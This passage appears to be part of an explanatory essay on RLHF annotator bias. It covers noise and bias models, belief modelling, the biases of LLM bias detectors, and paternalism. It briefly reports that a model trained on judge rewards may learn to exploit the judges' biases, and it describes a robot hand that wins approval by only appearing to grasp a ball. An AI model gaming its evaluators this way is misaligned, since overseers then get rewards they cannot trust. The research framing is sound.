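| A rule of logic or a known answer | Annotators want the correct answer | Probability, arithmetic, checkable facts | Tone, humor and other matters of taste |
| A language model's verdict | The model recognises mistakes that annotators make | The same tasks, after testing the model against known answers | Matters of taste, and mistakes the model shares |
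| Consistency over time | A real preference doesn't change between sessions | Finding careless choices and missing opinions | Repeated mistakes, and sincere changes of mind |
| Agreement with others | Most people judge correctly | Easy tasks with one right answer, such as counting names | The Linda problem, and questions of value |

A known answer is the strongest basis for telling bias from preference, but it isn't conclusive, because an annotator told to pick the "better" statement about Linda may not have been trying to pick the more probable one. Developers can remove most of this ambiguity by asking for the more probable statement, since annotators who accept that task also accept probability as the standard for their answers.

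No such instruction makes either the blunt or the gentle answer correct. Most annotators may prefer the gentle answer, but that doesn't show that the others made a mistake. An annotator who picks the gentle answer on Monday and the blunt one on Thursday may have formed a view on the spot each time, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, in which case there may be no settled preference to recover.

Developers could try to tell bias from preference by asking annotators to reconsider their answers. For the Linda problem, they could explain the conjunction rule and ask again. But an annotator's considered view of blunt comments could depend on which arguments the developer presents, and in what order. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment on the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, in which people disagreed about which choice was rational. Some changed their minds after hearing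 an argument for one of the answers. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that the order of questions affects how people assess their own values.

### What happens when the theory of error is wrong

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with known reward functions and various biases, then measured how much a learner could infer from their behavior. A learner with the right model of the bias could often learn more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. In small random environments, every type of bias they tried had this effect at some strengths, except one based on how people perceive gains and losses.

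A perfectly rational annotator always picks the better answer, whether it is better by 1 point or by 2, so their choices show only which answer is better. A noisy annotator with β = 1 picks the better answer 73 percent of the time in the first case and 88 percent in the second, so the proportions also show how much better it is. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems with two options, a noisy person's choice probabilities identify the reward function exactly, while a rational person's choices reveal nothing about it.

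In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all of them, so the learner gained almost no information about which one applied. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, but only when the reward function gave speed enough weight. From this driver, the learner gained about as much information as it would from narrowing four possibilities down to two.

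A learner that treated a biased person as merely noisy could reach worse conclusions than if it had ignored the behavior altogether. For example, a shortsighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they don't consider a larger one further away. A learner that assumes they considered both will conclude that the nearby reward is nearly as good or better. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed noise.

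The noise model in these tests had β = 10, which assumes that people rarely make mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues found that most of the harm comes from overestimating β, and that fitting it reduces the damage from shortsightedness, so a lower β might have made the noise model look better. The tests also used only simulated people, who acted in an environment instead of comparing answers. Still, standard RLHF also treats bias as noise when it uses one β for everyone.

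Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how accurate the learner's model of human error has to be. They prove that, in the worst case, for tasks with a continuous range of actions, a person can behave almost exactly as the learner expects and still have a very different reward function from the one it infers, with a squared error more than half the largest possible value. However, the proof relies on a person who deviates from the model at precisely the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely in practice. It also requires a continuous range of actions, which a choice between two answers doesn't have.

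Their more hopeful theorem puts a limit on the average error:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person

The model's error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from the real ones. The constant c reflects how sharply behavior responds to the reward, and is about β²/4 for a choice between two answers of similar quality.

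If a bias missing from the model of human error moves the choices between two equally good answers from 50 to 53 percent, the false reward gap is 0.12 at β = 1 but 1.2 at β = 0.1. A small mistake in the error model therefore distorts the inferred rewards most on the questions where people are least reliable, which are the ones a scenario-level β is meant to handle.

The theorem requires behavior to respond smoothly to the reward, so if raising a reward makes an option less popular, raising it further must not make the option popular again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition, though in their simulations of biased behavior, reward errors were still small when the model of the person was nearly right. They also assume that a correct model of the person would identify a single reward function, which sets aside the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raise.

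In one test with real people, ten participants played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad, and a learner had to infer the pad's location from how they flew. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's estimate improved as the researchers changed its model of the player from a near-perfect pilot to one that imitated the participants. This is encouraging, but the researchers could check the estimate because they knew where the pad was. When people compare a blunt comment with a gentle one, there is no known true difference in reward to check against.

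### Modelling what annotators believe

Some annotators want the right things but are mistaken about what they are looking at. In *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré describe an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to have grasped it, so people approved. If developers knew what the viewers believed, they could treat the approval as a reward for grasping the ball rather than for hovering in front of it.

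In their model, an evaluator's score for an output is a sum over its features, such as valid code or a security flaw:

score = sum of (how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present × how much the evaluator values it)

Suppose a programmer gives 1 point to a valid piece of code and −4 to a similar piece with a security flaw that they notice, so the flaw lowers their score by 5 points. They also give 1 point to a third piece because they miss its flaw. A developer who knows that the programmer missed the flaw can correct the score to −4, which is what the programmer would have given after spotting it.

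If the programmer never notices a security flaw, their scores contain no information about how much they dislike security flaws. A reward function that favors these flaws would then fit the scores as well as one that penalizes them. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the features people believe they see are varied enough to account for the features of every possible output. In practice, people can often miss a type of flaw, as long as they sometimes notice it.

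This approach corrects people's beliefs without changing their values. It might suit the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study, who overlooked many errors in confident answers but presumably did not want them. It would not change the choice of an annotator who prefers gentle comments and understands both answers, because that annotator has no false belief to correct.

The difficulty is finding out what annotators believe. Lang and Forré suggest prompting a language model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier version of the model from during training, which might share people's blind spots. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and did not test it.

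### Detectors with biases of their own

Horter and colleagues expect language models to be better at recognising a bias than at avoiding it, because the models' training data probably includes material on how to recognise biases. This is plausible for textbook examples, though the Linda problem is a reason for caution even there. It may not hold for less familiar examples.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that assigns a probability to each option, on two versions of a conjunction problem. Jev was right all 500 times on the original and wrong all 500 times on the edited version, where it gave the correct answer an average probability of less than 3 percent. A bias detector that behaved like this would catch the fallacy in its famous form but penalise annotators who avoided it in the edited version.

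A detector could also flag the fallacy where there is none. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) includes an altered Linda puzzle in which the sketch says that she is active in the feminist movement. The question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the feminist movement, so the second answer is obviously right. The paper presents the reasoning of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, as an example of how the familiar puzzle can mislead a model. Newer models may do better, but a detector that mistook the altered puzzle for the original would reduce the weight of a correct choice.

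The mistakes of more capable models are not necessarily less human-like. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tested 38 models on 383 problems designed to trigger particular human fallacies. In models rated higher on Chatbot Arena, a larger share of errors matched the predicted fallacies, though this doesn't mean that these models made more errors overall. This is a problem for bias detection because a detector is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the annotators. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) goes further, arguing that language models amplify human biases, and do so more with each generation.

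Anchoring is a particular problem because the detector reads the same prompt as the annotator, including any misleading number. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested judges with randomised earlier scores, which contained no information about the answer's quality, and concludes that such scores compromise a judge's independence. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tests nine judge biases, including "fallacy oversight", the tendency to look only at whether the final result is correct and ignore logical errors in the reasoning, which a bias detector should notice.

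Several remedies reduce bias, but none removes it entirely. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), letting models reason before answering raised their average results on bias tests from 83–91 percent to 91–94 percent. These averages exclude the bias towards long answers, which was harder to fix. Letting a judge gather evidence may not be enough either. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges confirmed that an AI agent had moved all 200 rows of a database, but one had also seen a false warning attributed to an expert. That judge scored the work 0.70 instead of 0.99 and failed it.

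*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that using several judges reduces the errors that differ between them, but not the ones they share. Its judges' ratings of how wordy answers were had a correlation of 0.87 with length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. This isn't clearly a mistake, since length is a reasonable clue to wordiness, but it shows that several judges can rely on the same simple cue.

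Most of these studies asked models to answer questions or rate answers, not to decide whether an annotator's choice was biased, so developers would need to test that directly. They could use the design of *CogBias* (2026), which is separate from Malberg and colleagues' dataset of the same name. *CogBias* presents each problem with and without the element that triggers the bias, and uses only problems whose answers a computer can calculate. A good detector should flag the wrong choice in both versions and never the right one. Such a test would still cover only known biases, a limitation that *BiasScope* (2026) finds in most existing tests of judges.

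A detector's mistakes also matter more in training than in a one-off evaluation. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that when judges provide the reward, the model being trained may learn to exploit their biases. Horter and colleagues' detector only affects how the feedback is weighted, so the language model can't exploit it directly, but the reward model can still learn its errors.

### The charge of paternalism

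Even a very accurate detector would leave an ethical objection. Annotators say which answer they prefer, and a company uses software to judge that they didn't really mean it. The annotators may never find out, and they have no chance to explain their choices. Lowering β doesn't reverse a choice, but it can let one annotator outweigh three who disagree.

Horter and colleagues cite research in which people sometimes wanted machines to follow the intention behind an instruction rather than its literal wording. Their main reply is that they intervene only where psychologists have documented errors.

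This reply is convincing for the Linda problem when annotators are asked to pick the more probable statement. They are judging probability, not expressing a personal wish, so discounting a mistake is closer to quality control than to paternalism. The same applies when an annotator overlooks a factual error.

This argument is weaker as a defense of using the method in general. The experiments show that many people make a certain mistake, not that a particular annotator made it. The formula for β also isn't limited to situations that psychologists have studied. Horter and colleagues stayed within those situations by using datasets built around known biases. On ordinary prompts, their Mistral detector would still have to rate one of the two answers as more biased, even if the only difference was that one was blunt and the other gentle.

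Psychologists have also documented patterns that aren't clearly mistakes. Horter and colleagues mention that people are more sensitive to losses than to gains of the same size, and that this may affect their feedback. But a person may truly dislike losing $100 more than they would enjoy winning it. An experiment can measure this tendency, but calling it irrational requires a judgment about how people ought to weigh losses. Armstrong and Mindermann note that basic intuitions about rationality vary between cultures and between people in the same culture.

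Horter and colleagues also argue that mental shortcuts help people who have little time, but that language models don't face the same limits and needn't copy them. Users may accept a chatbot's answers with little questioning, so passing on a bias could harm them. This is a good reason to train a chatbot on correct answers to the Linda problem, whatever annotators truly prefer, but it doesn't justify claiming that the training recovers a hidden preference. It also doesn't help decide whether comments on a short story should be blunt or gentle, where the annotators' stated preferences may be the best evidence available.
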